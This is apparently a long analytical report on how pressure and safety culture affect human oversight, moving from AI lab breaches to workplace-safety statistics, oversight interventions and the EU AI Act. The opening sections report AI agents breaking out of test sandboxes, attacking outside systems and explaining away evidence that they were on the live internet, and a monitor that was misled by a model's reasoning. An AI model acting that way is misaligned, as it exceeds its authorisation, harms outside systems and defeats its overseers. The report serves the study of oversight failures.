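Anthropic suspects that the hurried training tasks at least partly caused the breaches. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, and in simulations the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same cybersecurity simulations. This shows that flawed tasks can produce such behaviour, but not that they did so in Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying breach.

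Anthropic later investigated but found no definitive root cause. Mythos 5 had repeatedly explained away evidence that it was on the real internet, so the company searched the model's training logs for similar biased reasoning. It found examples, but they did not become more common as training went on, whereas one would expect an increase if the tasks were rewarding such reasoning.

Anthropic also had to correct its first account of the breaches. In July it described them as closer to operational failures and said Claude appeared to think the targets were part of a simulation. It later concluded that the models had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have made such strong claims. It said its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That was a good reason to hurry, but the resulting mistake made Anthropic's product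 look better than it was.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic. Outsiders know about OpenAI partly through leaked emails and a departing safety lead, and similar material from inside Anthropic might be less flattering than its own account. That account shows that Anthropic made some expensive decisions in favour of safety, but the evidence is too uneven to rank the two cultures reliably.

### Hindsight and surprise

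The incidents at both companies have possible explanations that owe little to pressure or culture. A serious one is that hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were at the time. The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate, but people who list warning signs after a breach leave out the alerts that came to nothing. If OpenAI's responders dealt with a hundred alerts like the one on 27 June every month and the other 99 were harmless, letting the test continue might have been reasonable, depending on how much harm a breach would have done and how much disruption an unnecessary stop would have caused. OpenAI's account of the alert doesn't include a count of similar alerts or of how many were harmless.

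OpenAI also says that its controls reflected its understanding of the threat at the time. The agents exploited previously unknown weaknesses, and the company calls the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. This is a fair defence of what it did in May but a weaker one for July, because staff found on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal server, and the tests restarted two days later.

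Another technical cause was the test itself. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators say that some may be impossible. Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not succeed rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to take part in the message board. Anyone who checked earlier results could have seen how many tasks were unsolved, but the agents' response would have been harder to predict.

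The companies also had a sound reason to switch off safeguards, because a filter that blocks dangerous actions would hide what a model can do. A monitor that only alerts a person need not have this effect. After the breach, OpenAI ran an automatic reviewer, which it offers to customers, on logs of the attack. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each log tested. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three breaches it disclosed in July.

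Both companies therefore had safeguards for ordinary customers that they did not use on some of their riskiest tests, even just to raise alerts. This resembles Uber's decision to run without Volvo's emergency braking. However, the companies tested these tools after the incidents, when they already knew what to look for. One of Anthropic's new monitors would still have missed the Mythos 5 breach, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

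A case at the UK AI Security Institute suggests that testers can have trouble controlling models even without a commercial deadline. On 4 August the institute, a government body that doesn't sell models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. The case is not closely comparable to the others, because the institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

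### Telling a cultural cause from a technical one

Fixing the software should end a purely technical problem, but if the cause is cultural, staff will probably miss or discount the next warning too. OpenAI's July repair came close to testing this. Staff closed the weaknesses they had found, but agents found others within days, and the leaders still did not know what two groups of colleagues had seen. That looks like an organisational failure, but the new weaknesses alone can't show that the cause was cultural, because any large computer system has undiscovered flaws.

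More specific questions help to separate the explanations.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Did anyone notice trouble before the harm? | Yes, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July | Apparently not |
| Was a suitable precaution already available? | Yes, an automatic reviewer used by customers | Yes, checking that the sandbox was sealed |
| Did deadlines affect oversight? | Reported emails suggest so, but they are undated | Training tasks outpaced vetting, with no proven link to the breaches |
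| What did managers do when safety work would cause delay? | Restarted tests after two days in July, but cancelled a release in September | Froze training changes in April and paused outside cyber tests after the breaches |

The first row is stronger evidence for an organisational explanation at OpenAI than anything its critics have said about its values. OpenAI itself reported that some employees had information that the people in charge lacked. Deadlines may plausibly have caused the breach, but the evidence for that is much thinner. Anthropic's lack of oversight of its partners' tests is also well established, because the company has admitted it. But its managers' response to the problems they knew about makes it harder to argue that its safety culture was weak in general.

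A few internal documents would reduce the remaining doubt. The on-call log for 27 June may record why the responders advised against stopping, and the dates on the two employees' emails would show whether executives had received their warning before the breach. It would also help to know how often staff had stopped earlier tests and how their managers had reacted. Anthropic's agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information with METR's investigators for an initial eight weeks. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing the practices that had shaped its response.

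## How strong is the statistical evidence that pressure and weak safety culture cause failures?

The cases so far, from the Tempe crash to the breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic, come from inquiries into incidents. They show how pressure or a weak safety culture can cause human oversight to fail, but not how often this happens or whether organisations under less pressure do better. Answering those questions requires data on organisations that had no incident.

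### What accident reports leave out

Suppose 800 out of 1,000 organisations work under heavy schedule pressure, and ten of the 1,000 have a serious accident in a given year. If pressure makes no difference to the risk, about eight of the ten accident reports will still accurately mention it, because pressure is so common. If pressure triples the risk, about nine of the ten will mention it. Someone who read only the reports could hardly tell the two cases apart. They would also need to know how common pressure was in the other 990 organisations, which nobody investigates.

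Investigators also know the outcome, and since Reason's work became standard, they have learned to look for organisational causes. They would find some in almost any large company if they looked hard enough.

Accident reports are still the best evidence of how a failure happens, because no survey has the kind of detail that the NTSB had about Uber. But finding out whether pressure or culture changes the rate of failure requires comparing failure rates where pressure or culture differs.

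### What the pooled surveys found

Most of the comparisons use surveys of safety climate, which ask staff how much priority safety gets where they work. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) is a meta-analysis that statistically pooled the results of 90 studies. It separated individual workers' opinions of the climate from opinions shared across a work group or organisation.

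The table gives their main results as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. For each correlation, the last column gives an estimate of how many of 100 workers or groups in the worse half for climate or pressure would also be in the worse half for behaviour or accidents. If there were no relationship, the number would be 50.

| Relationship | Evidence | Correlation | Also in the worse half, out of 100 |
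|---|---|---|---|
| Climate and safe behaviour, individuals | 31 samples, 15,327 workers | 0.49 | 66 |
| Climate and safe behaviour, groups | 10 samples, 598 groups | 0.51 | 67 |
| Climate and accidents, individuals | 27 samples, 27,639 workers | −0.14 | 54 |
| Climate and accidents, groups | 13 samples, 421 groups | −0.39 | 63 |
| Work pressure and accidents, individuals | 15 samples, 21,109 workers | 0.07 | 52 |

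The translation assumes that both measures follow bell curves. Accident counts don't, so the last column is only a rough guide. The correlations are also slightly stronger than the observed ones, because Christian and colleagues corrected them for unreliable questionnaires. Without the correction, the correlation for groups and accidents is −0.34.

Safety climate correlates much more strongly with behaviour than with accidents, and luck is probably a large part of the reason. Someone who skips a precaution usually doesn't have an accident. Even safe behaviour had a correlation of only −0.31 with accidents. A group's record averages out some of its members' luck, which helps to explain why climate correlates more strongly with accidents for groups than for individuals. The group correlation of −0.39 would mean that differences in climate account for about 15% of the variation in accidents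 between groups. That is a lot for one survey score, but most of the variation has other sources.

Workers who scored higher on conscientiousness had fewer accidents. The correlation was −0.26, stronger than the one between accidents and an individual's opinion of the safety climate. This result rests on only four samples, but it is a reason to think that the choice of overseer matters.

The evidence on pressure is much weaker than the evidence on climate. Among individuals, the average correlation between work pressure and accidents was close to zero, and Christian and colleagues estimated that in most settings it lay between −0.07 and 0.22. For groups they report a correlation of 0.33, but from just three samples and 103 groups, and the paper is inconsistent about the sign. In the text, more pressure goes with more accidents, while the confidence interval in the table is entirely negative.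 The positive correlation is more likely, since groups under more pressure also behaved less safely. A real effect of that size would not be surprising, but three samples can't establish one.

A later meta-analysis, *The effect of challenge and hindrance stressors on safety behavior* (2012), also found little connection. It reported that "challenge stressors" had almost no relationship with injuries or compliance, and a small positive one with near misses. Psychologists usually count time pressure and workload as challenge stressors, along with demands such as responsibility that people may find rewarding. Averaging across such a mixed group could hide a harmful effect of time pressure, and the near-miss result may be a sign of one.

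Nahrgang, Morgeson and Hofmann (2011), in *Safety at Work*, pooled 203 samples with more than 186,000 people to compare the demands of a job with the resources that help people do it. The most important demand differed between industries, but a supportive environment explained the most variation in every industry. This fits the idea that poor support is a general problem, while the most harmful kind of pressure may depend on the work.

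More recent work has partly shifted to studying what produces a good or bad safety climate. *How is safety climate formed* (2019) pooled studies on this question and relied on the earlier meta-analyses for the connection between climate and accidents, which is well established as a correlation.

### Do accidents come first?

Injuries can worsen a group's view of its safety climate. Workers who have just seen a colleague lose a finger may well decide that their managers don't care about safety. Researchers who then survey them and compare their answers with last year's injuries will find that a poor climate goes with more injuries, even though the injury came first. Only 12 of the 90 studies in the 2009 meta-analysis followed people over time.

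Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, grouped studies by whether the injuries occurred before or after the safety climate survey. A group's safety climate had a correlation of −0.29 with earlier injuries, based on ten samples, and −0.24 with later injuries, based on 11 samples and about 450 groups. For individual workers, they found only one study of later injuries, with 49 participants.

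The difference between −0.29 and −0.24 is too small to show that injuries affect climate more than climate affects injuries. More importantly, a survey gives some warning of future injuries, so the relationship can't be entirely a reaction to past accidents. But the warning is unreliable. Beus and colleagues estimated that the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.65 to 0.18 depending on the setting, a range that includes workplaces where the climate score wouldn't help predict injuries.

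The relationship between survey results and later injuries also weakened as researchers counted injuries over longer periods. The average period was about nine months. The favourable survey on the Snorre A platform was taken the year before the blowout, so any predictive value it had was nearly gone by then.

Surveying workers before counting injuries doesn't rule out a third cause. A plant with old, dangerous machines may have injuries every year and workers who rate its safety poorly every year, so each will predict the other, whichever is measured first. Some questionnaires build in this problem by asking how dangerous the job is. Beus and colleagues found such questions in half of the questionnaires they judged to contain irrelevant questions. Roofers will rate their job as more dangerous than librarians will, and will also have more injuries, whatever their managers think about safety.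 Studies can reduce the problem by comparing groups that do the same work, and by checking whether safety climate predicts a change from each group's earlier injury rate.

Staff's view of their managers' commitment to safety was the most dependable predictor of later injuries in the surveys. Its correlation with injuries was −0.30, and it was the only measure for which the estimated range of correlations across settings excluded zero. Good scores for safety procedures and for communication went with slightly more injuries later, though with 96 groups this could easily be chance. If it isn't, one explanation is that organisations write more procedures where the work is more dangerous.

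### One questionnaire for cause and effect

When a worker rates her managers and her own behaviour on the same form, her mood can affect both answers. An angry worker may describe her managers as careless and also remember more accidents. Someone who wants to seem agreeable may give everything high marks. Either tendency produces a correlation between the answers, even if the managers have no effect on safety. In the 2009 meta-analysis, workers themselves supplied 92% of the information about their behaviour or accidents.

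Christian and colleagues could check whether mood had created the relationship between climate and accidents by comparing workers' accounts with medical and official records. If it had, the relationship should have been weaker in the records. It was stronger, at −0.20 in the records against −0.13 in workers' accounts for individuals, and −0.42 against −0.21 for groups. The group comparison is shaky because only two samples used groups' own accounts. But the results are good evidence that the relationship is not just an effect of self-reporting.

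The evidence on behaviour is weaker. Almost all of the individual results came from self-reports, so the impressive 0.49 is the figure in the table that most needs an independent check.

### Injuries that nobody records

Records have a different weakness because they include only the injuries that somebody reports. Beus and colleagues cite a 2009 audit by the US Government Accountability Office suggesting that workers may leave up to two thirds of injuries and illnesses unreported, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. *Pressure to Produce = Pressure to Reduce Accident Reporting?* (2013), by Tahira Probst and Maja Graso, found that copper miners who felt more production pressure had more negative attitudes to reporting accidents. It also linked this pressure to under-reporting.

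Underreporting can make pressure look harmless. Suppose a relaxed plant has 20 injuries in a year and reports 90% of them, while a hurried plant of the same size has 30 and reports 60%. Both plants record 18 injuries. A researcher who relied on these records would conclude that hurry made no difference, when it had raised injuries by half.

Under-reporting is a reason to think that the true effects of pressure and poor safety climate are larger than the recorded ones. Edmondson's finding that hospital units with better leadership had more detected errors supports this. How much larger is unknown, and assuming a large hidden effect whenever the recorded one is small would make the theory impossible to refute. Measuring outcomes that are hard to hide, such as deaths or emergency reactor shutdowns, is a better way to deal with under-reporting than applying a correction factor.

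### Sixty-three nuclear plants

The study closest to the work of overseers covers US nuclear power. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance in U.S. nuclear power operations* (2014), Stephanie Morrow, Kenneth Koves and Valerie Barnes used a survey of 2,876 people at 63 sites, nearly all the nuclear power sites in the country. They compared each site's answers with measures of its performance at the time and the following year.

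Sites with better survey results tended to perform better at the time. The evidence for the following year was less clear, and the researchers called for longer studies.

The design avoids several of the problems above. The performance measures did not come from the questionnaire, the sites all do similar work under one regulator, and almost every site was included, so the researchers could not have picked only the troubled ones. But although there may be thousands of respondents, the study can compare only 63 sites. With that number, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 before researchers would normally distinguish it from chance. The pooled correlation between climate and later injuries is 0.24 in size. A study like this would miss a real effect that large about half the time, so the unclear result for the following year counts neither for nor against the theory.

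Staff also know when their plant is in trouble with the regulator, so the relationship at the time of the survey may partly reflect staff rating the plant's culture lower because of that trouble.

### Missed forecasts and sold reactors

Surveys measure how much pressure staff feel. Two studies in economics and accounting instead look at cases where firms had a financial reason to increase pressure, and they reach different conclusions.

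In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017), Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel used injury data that US workplaces had supplied to the government. They found higher rates of injury and illness at firms that had exactly met or only just beaten stock analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that had missed the forecasts or beaten them comfortably. Firms that only just reach a forecast are more likely to have strained to do so, by working people harder or postponing maintenance and training.

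The details support a causal reading. Firms that narrowly beat the profit forecast also showed signs of heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which are the ways pressure would be expected to cause injuries. The relationship was stronger where unions had less presence. The comparison group must also include some firms that tried to reach the forecast and missed, which would make the measured difference too small. Firms were not randomly assigned to narrowly beat the forecast, however. A late rush of orders could both raise profits above it and cause injuries, even if no manager compromised safety to please investors.

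Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no harm to safety from the sale of US nuclear reactors to companies that sold power competitively. Utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to such companies after reforms to electricity markets, and critics feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman used a method called difference in differences, which compares the change at the sold reactors with the change at the others over the same years. For example, if yearly incidents fell from ten to eight at sold reactors and from ten to nine at the rest, the estimated effect of the sale would be one fewer incident a year. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the sales.

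Safety did not get worse after the sales, and it improved on some of the measures, which included fires and workers' exposure to radiation. This is stronger evidence than a survey correlation, because the sales are explained more by market reform than by how safe particular reactors were, and because each reactor is compared partly with its own earlier record. It counts against any general claim that competition reduces safety. Rasmussen's model would have predicted at least some decline.

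The two findings can both be true. A competitive owner earns nothing while a reactor is shut down, so it has a commercial reason to prevent the safety problems that cause shutdowns. An injured warehouse worker, by contrast, costs a large firm little compared with the fall in its share price after a missed forecast. Whether a company quickly pays for its safety failures may matter more than how much commercial pressure it faces. The reactor sales also brought in new managers, who may have been better at the job, and the regulator kept inspectors at the sold reactors, in line with high-reliability research.

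Neither study measured pressure on individuals. A new owner could have responded to its incentives by rushing control-room staff or by funding better maintenance, and the plant's record would not show which.

### From cut fingers to disasters

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary injuries. Some safety researchers think that a pattern of small accidents warns of large ones. It probably does when both have the same causes, but a refinery explosion has little in common with a fall from a ladder. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reported in 2007 that BP had relied on injury rates to judge how well it was controlling the danger of fires and explosions, and that those rates had given it false confidence.

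In Beus and colleagues' analysis, the observed correlation between safety climate and later injuries was −0.24 for minor and serious injuries together, but −0.08 for only those serious enough for official reporting. The second figure comes from just two samples, and the difference could be due to chance, but the results do not support the assumption that what predicts small accidents predicts large ones equally well.

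Disasters are too rare to test directly whether poor safety culture causes them. If 100 reactors each had a one in 10,000 chance of a serious accident every year, there would be an 82% chance of no accident at all in 20 years. If poor culture doubled the risk at every reactor, that chance would still be 67%. Researchers couldn't tell from 20 years without an accident whether the risk had doubled, so they have to study less serious events that could have developed into disasters. In *Leading and lagging*, Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010) took this approach by relating safety climate to process safety incidents, which are failures to contain hazardous materials or energy in an industrial plant.

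### Hardly anyone has studied overseers

The 2009 meta-analysis covers workers in many occupations, including steelworkers, coal miners, nurses and hairdressers. Some worked in chemical plants or offshore, where their jobs may have included watching automated equipment. But the studies measured whether workers followed safety rules, helped with safety or got hurt, not whether they caught a machine's errors.

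The gap between studies of workplace injuries and failures of oversight is large, because an overseer's miss usually hurts somebody else. When a radiologist overlooks a bleed, her hospital's staff injury statistics don't change. The results for speaking up and reporting hazards are probably the most relevant to her work. Results about helmets and ladders suggest that staff respond to what managers reward. It would be surprising if overseers didn't, but this is an argument by analogy.

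A study could fill much of the gap by planting errors in the overseers' normal work. It could follow, for example, 40 teams that check an AI system's output, such as code or scans. Staff outside the teams would insert known errors, along with harmless oddities that a nervous checker might wrongly reject, and remove both before they could do damage. Because the researchers would know the right answer each time, they could count misses and false alarms and calculate the teams' sensitivity and stopping threshold.

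A lottery then assigns each team to one of four groups. The first gets a smaller quota, and so more time for each item. The second keeps the old quota, but time spent stopping and querying the machine no longer counts against it. The third gets both changes, and the fourth gets neither. If more time mainly improves sensitivity, hurry was preventing people from seeing the errors. If removing the penalty mainly lowers the threshold, people had been seeing signs of trouble and letting them pass. Easing pressure is also easier to defend than adding it to see who fails.

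Researchers would need about 260 planted errors under each condition to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the share caught from 84% to 74%. They would need somewhat more because the same people would judge many of the errors. Forty teams could judge that many in a few months.

The effect of culture is harder to test, because researchers cannot randomly assign a team ten years of managers who welcomed bad news. They could survey half of each team about the safety climate at the start and test the other half's checking, so that nobody's mood affected both scores. They would then have to follow the teams for years to see whether a poor climate predicted a decline in checking from each team's own starting level. Even then, something else, such as a shrinking budget, might have damaged both the climate and the checking.

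Planting errors would also change the job, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. A team that sees a planted error every morning will probably catch a larger share of errors than a team that sees a real one twice a year. The researchers would have to plant very few errors and run the study for much longer, or accept that their results probably overstate how well overseers usually perform.

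## What protects overseers from pressure, and does it work?

Most trials of measures that could protect overseers took place in hospitals, factories and on building sites. Researchers counted medical mistakes, missing guard rails and deaths, but did not measure whether people caught more of a machine's errors.

### Shorter shifts and more staff

Limits on working hours deal with one kind of poor support, too little rest. In a 2004 trial led by Christopher Landrigan, interns in a Boston hospital's intensive care units worked either the traditional schedule, with shifts of 24 hours or more, or one with much shorter shifts. They made serious medical errors 36% more often on the traditional schedule.

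Landrigan and colleagues later made a similar comparison in six US children's intensive care units and in 2020 reported the opposite result. Trainee doctors made 97 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the schedule without long shifts and 79 on the schedule with them. Trainees on the shorter shifts also had more patients each, an average of 8.8 instead of 6.7. When the researchers adjusted for this, the shorter shifts no longer looked harmful. The adjustment is less reliable than the trial, and the units varied, with errors rising on the shorter shifts in three, falling in one and staying about the same in two. But the adjusted result suggests that an organisation that shortens shifts also has to add staff to cover the lost hours.

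Minimum staffing levels address that second problem. In 2016 the Australian state of Queensland required some of its hospitals to have at least one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others. The odds of a patient dying within 30 days fell by 11% in the hospitals covered by the rule but did not fall in the others. The state had not chosen the hospitals at random, so other differences between the two groups may explain part of the result.

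A minimum staffing rule that counts only the people in the building would not have helped in the Washington tower, where enough controllers were on duty but one was still doing two jobs. A rule for overseers has to set how many people must be at their stations and how much each can be required to watch.

### A second person

Adding a colleague is the most obvious remedy for a lapse of attention, and Uber adopted it after the Tempe crash. In the most direct test of this remedy, Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that two-person crews did no better than people working alone. The 144 participants, all students, flew a simulator with an automated aid. The aid failed to announce six events and gave wrong advice six times, although the gauges were always right.

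On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, with no detectable difference between crews and individuals. If two crew members had each missed events independently at that rate, both would have missed the same event only about 0.6 times. But the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons. The experiment therefore tested a helper with other work to do, as many real helpers have, including Uber's original second operator, who had a laptop to attend to. It did not test a second person who has no other task and forms a judgement before hearing the first person's.

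The researchers also tried cheaper measures. Some participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid, and some had been told in training that they must check each one. Neither measure made a detectable difference. Explaining the errors that people tend to make with automation did help. Participants who heard this explanation followed the wrong advice 2.6 times out of six, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce, perhaps because, without any advice to check, they had no reason to look.

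### The right to stop

Giving overseers the right to stop work is meant to counter production pressure by letting them intervene without a manager's permission. There seems to be no trial of this with people who watch machines, but a large hospital trial tested something similar. In the MERIT study (*The Lancet*, 2005), researchers randomly chose 12 of 23 Australian hospitals to set up a medical emergency team. Any staff member could call the team if a patient's pulse, breathing or other signs crossed a set limit, or if they were worried about the patient.

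Staff in these hospitals made almost three times as many emergency calls as staff in the others. But cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care were about as common, at 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in these hospitals and 5.9 in the others. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria for a call and later went into intensive care.

The hospitals had spent only four months introducing the system, and a longer trial might have gone better. But the nurses had a written rule, a number to ring and a team whose job was to come, so the 30% suggests that an organisation can't solve the problem just by announcing that anyone may stop the work. Some nurses probably didn't notice that the patient had crossed a limit. Others may have noticed and hesitated, as the threshold formula would predict if they still saw a downside to calling.

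Organisations can make stopping easier by giving the decision to people who lose nothing by it. After the *Columbia* disaster, the investigation board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, with no responsibility for schedule or cost, to approve any departure from the requirements. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) proposes something similar for OpenAI. Before a halted test restarts, the company's safety team should assess what research and security staff have found, and should be able to refuse the restart. The company would have to record its evidence and reasons for every restart.

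A safety team with the power to refuse a restart would have addressed the weakness in OpenAI's July response, when staff repaired a server and treated the repair as sufficient reason to carry on. The people who wanted to restart would have had to show that the test was safe, so the safety team would not have needed to prove that it was dangerous. However, nobody has tested whether such teams work better than ordinary management, and a team may rarely use its power to refuse if the chief executive appoints its head and dislikes delays.

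### Reporting to somebody else

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction on the approach to Washington's Dulles airport and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US government created the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others send in accounts of errors and hazards, and NASA removes anything that could identify the sender before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration, which pays for the system, has agreed not to use the reports to punish people. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

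NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System puts just culture into practice. NASA neither employs nor regulates the pilots, so the system avoids the main flaw in Boeing's Speak Up system, where a complaint could end up with a manager in the employee's own reporting line. NASA's system has received more than two million reports, so people evidently trust it enough to use it.

Its effect on accidents is much harder to determine. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and collision warnings have also improved, and no controlled experiment has compared similar countries with and without such a system.

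A bonus for an AI team with no incidents could undermine any system meant to protect overseers from pressure. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks, a workplace health specialist, gave a similar warning about rewards for accident-free work.

### Feedback for supervisors

If staff judge the priority of safety by what their supervisor says from day to day, changing those conversations should change the safety climate. Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, tested this at a heavy manufacturing plant. They argue that almost every company has a safety-first policy, so workers learn very little from it and instead learn the real priorities from what their supervisors ask for when safety and speed conflict.

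The researchers randomly assigned supervisors to receive feedback or not. They asked seven to nine of each supervisor's workers how much of their most recent conversation with him had concerned safety, productivity and teamwork. Over 12 weeks, each supervisor in the feedback group had two private sessions on the results, which aimed to get him to discuss safety and production together. A supervisor who spends ten minutes on the deadline and then adds "and work safely" shows his team that the deadline matters more. He does better to mention the particular rule they are likely to be tempted to break on a rush job.

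*Discourse-based safety climate improvement* (Zohar, 2014) tested a feedback programme in 14 paired work groups at a plant with 364 workers. Eight weeks after the programme, the feedback groups had improved on safety climate, teamwork, workload and independent safety audits, while the control groups had not changed on these measures. The audits are the more convincing evidence because they did not depend on workers' opinions. Workers' safety behaviour changed in both groups, so that result is weak evidence for the feedback. The trial was also small, and eight weeks is too short to show that supervisors kept up any changes they made.

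Pete Kines and colleagues (2010) tried similar coaching with foremen in Danish construction, an industry where, according to EU-OSHA, nobody had yet tested the approach. At the start, workers said that 6% to 16% of their conversations with the foreman touched on safety. After the coaching, the two coached gangs worked 7% and 12% more safely, mostly because of better railings and walkways, while three other gangs showed no significant change. Safety climate improved in only one coached gang, and in only one respect. The coaching therefore seems to have improved physical conditions on site more than it changed what workers said about safety.

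Other trials had similar results. *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety* (Zohar, 2002) describes a trial that gave supervisors weekly feedback and sent the same information to their managers. Schwatka (2019) describes an early programme of this kind after which workers wore earplugs more often and had fewer injuries. In health care, *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) reports that safety climate and behaviour improved after a programme that worked at several levels of the organisation.

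This is encouraging for a method that requires little more than some interviews and a few meetings, but the literature is small. Bronkhorst and colleagues could cite only eight earlier studies, three of them by Zohar and his co-authors, and journals are less likely to publish studies of programmes that failed. None of these trials measured whether anyone stopped a machine. Feedback also changes what a supervisor says but not the quota his own manager has set him, and workers will notice if he tells them to take their time while the quota stays the same.

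### The checklist that worked until it was compulsory

The surgical safety checklist is the best-known attempt to change how a team behaves under pressure. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are simple checks, such as whether this is the right patient. Others are meant to make people talk. In one, all the team members introduce themselves, so that a nurse who later has doubts has already spoken once.

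Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries and compared results before and after. Ontario later required its hospitals to report publicly whether they used one, and David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared results from the three months before and the three months after 101 hospitals adopted one.

| | Eight hospitals (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
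|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | Fell from 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications | Fell from 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The study could not rule out that the fall in deaths was real, which would mean about 64 fewer deaths in three months. It could rule out a fall close to the halving seen in 2009, because the data were consistent with a reduction of at most about 20% in the odds of death.

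The explanation most favourable to the checklist is that Ontario's hospitals didn't really use it. They reported nearly perfect compliance, but a nurse can tick 19 boxes without the team doing the checks. In the eight original hospitals, local teams taught the checklist and researchers tracked its use. Results from South Carolina fit this explanation. In the 14 hospitals there that completed a voluntary programme to introduce the checklist properly, deaths after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8%, while they rose slightly in the state's other hospitals. But hospitals that volunteer for such a programme and finish it are probably better run in other ways.

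Ontario also had less room to improve. In the 2009 study, the fall in deaths was clear only in the four hospitals in poorer countries. But having less room to improve cannot be the full explanation, because complications also fell substantially in the four hospitals in richer countries.

The sceptical explanation is that the 2009 study overstated the checklist's benefit. It had no control group, staff knew that researchers were watching, and a few minutes of conversation seems too little to produce such a large effect. A later trial with a stronger design introduced the checklist in surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals, one after another in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. So the checklist probably helps when a team uses it as intended, though less than the first study suggested. A government can't secure that benefit by requiring hospitals to report that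 they use the checklist.

An AI developer could easily repeat Ontario's experience. If a person must approve every risky action by an agent, the log will show an approval for each one, whether or not anyone read the request. The developer could test whether people are reading the requests by planting errors in some of them.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this support a legal duty. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also help overseers remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

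Article 26(2) requires organisations that use these systems, which the Act calls deployers, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The article therefore covers much of what poorly supported overseers lack, and a company that gave its reviewers 15 seconds per decision would have to explain how that met the requirement.

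The EU AI Act does not define "necessary support", so how much it requires is unclear. It sets no maximum workload, no minimum number of staff and no protection for a reviewer whose manager thinks she stops the system too often. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate verification matters, given how little the second person added in the simulator.

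These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review. It will be years before anyone can tell whether Article 26(2) has changed how organisations staff oversight.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that such rules can guarantee overseers an opportunity to intervene, but not that they can still tell when to do so. It recommends that professionals regularly practise without the AI, as pilots do without the autopilot, and that organisations require overseers to demonstrate that they can overrule the system. These are sensible responses to Bainbridge's worry about fading skill, but the article reports no trial of them.

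### Outside evaluators

Laws about overseers contain little about the managers who pressure them. An outside evaluator can examine those managers and does not depend on them for promotion.

Singh reports that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access comparable to that of employees. OpenAI also backed a provision in a proposed US law, the FRONTIER Act, that would make independent verification mandatory. For now, evaluators in the United States mostly depend on AI developers to invite them. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face breach, received over a thousand unredacted transcripts from OpenAI, but the agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI had investigated the breach and what it planned to fix. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledged that concern about being invited back by developers had influenced some of its judgements while it drafted and redacted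 the report. Although METR was set up to be independent, it faced pressure similar to that felt by Boeing's delegated engineers.

Outsiders can find things even with little access. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six reviewers examined Google DeepMind's published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough). In it, Google DeepMind claimed that the model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, partly because doing so would take the stealth of a highly skilled human. Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

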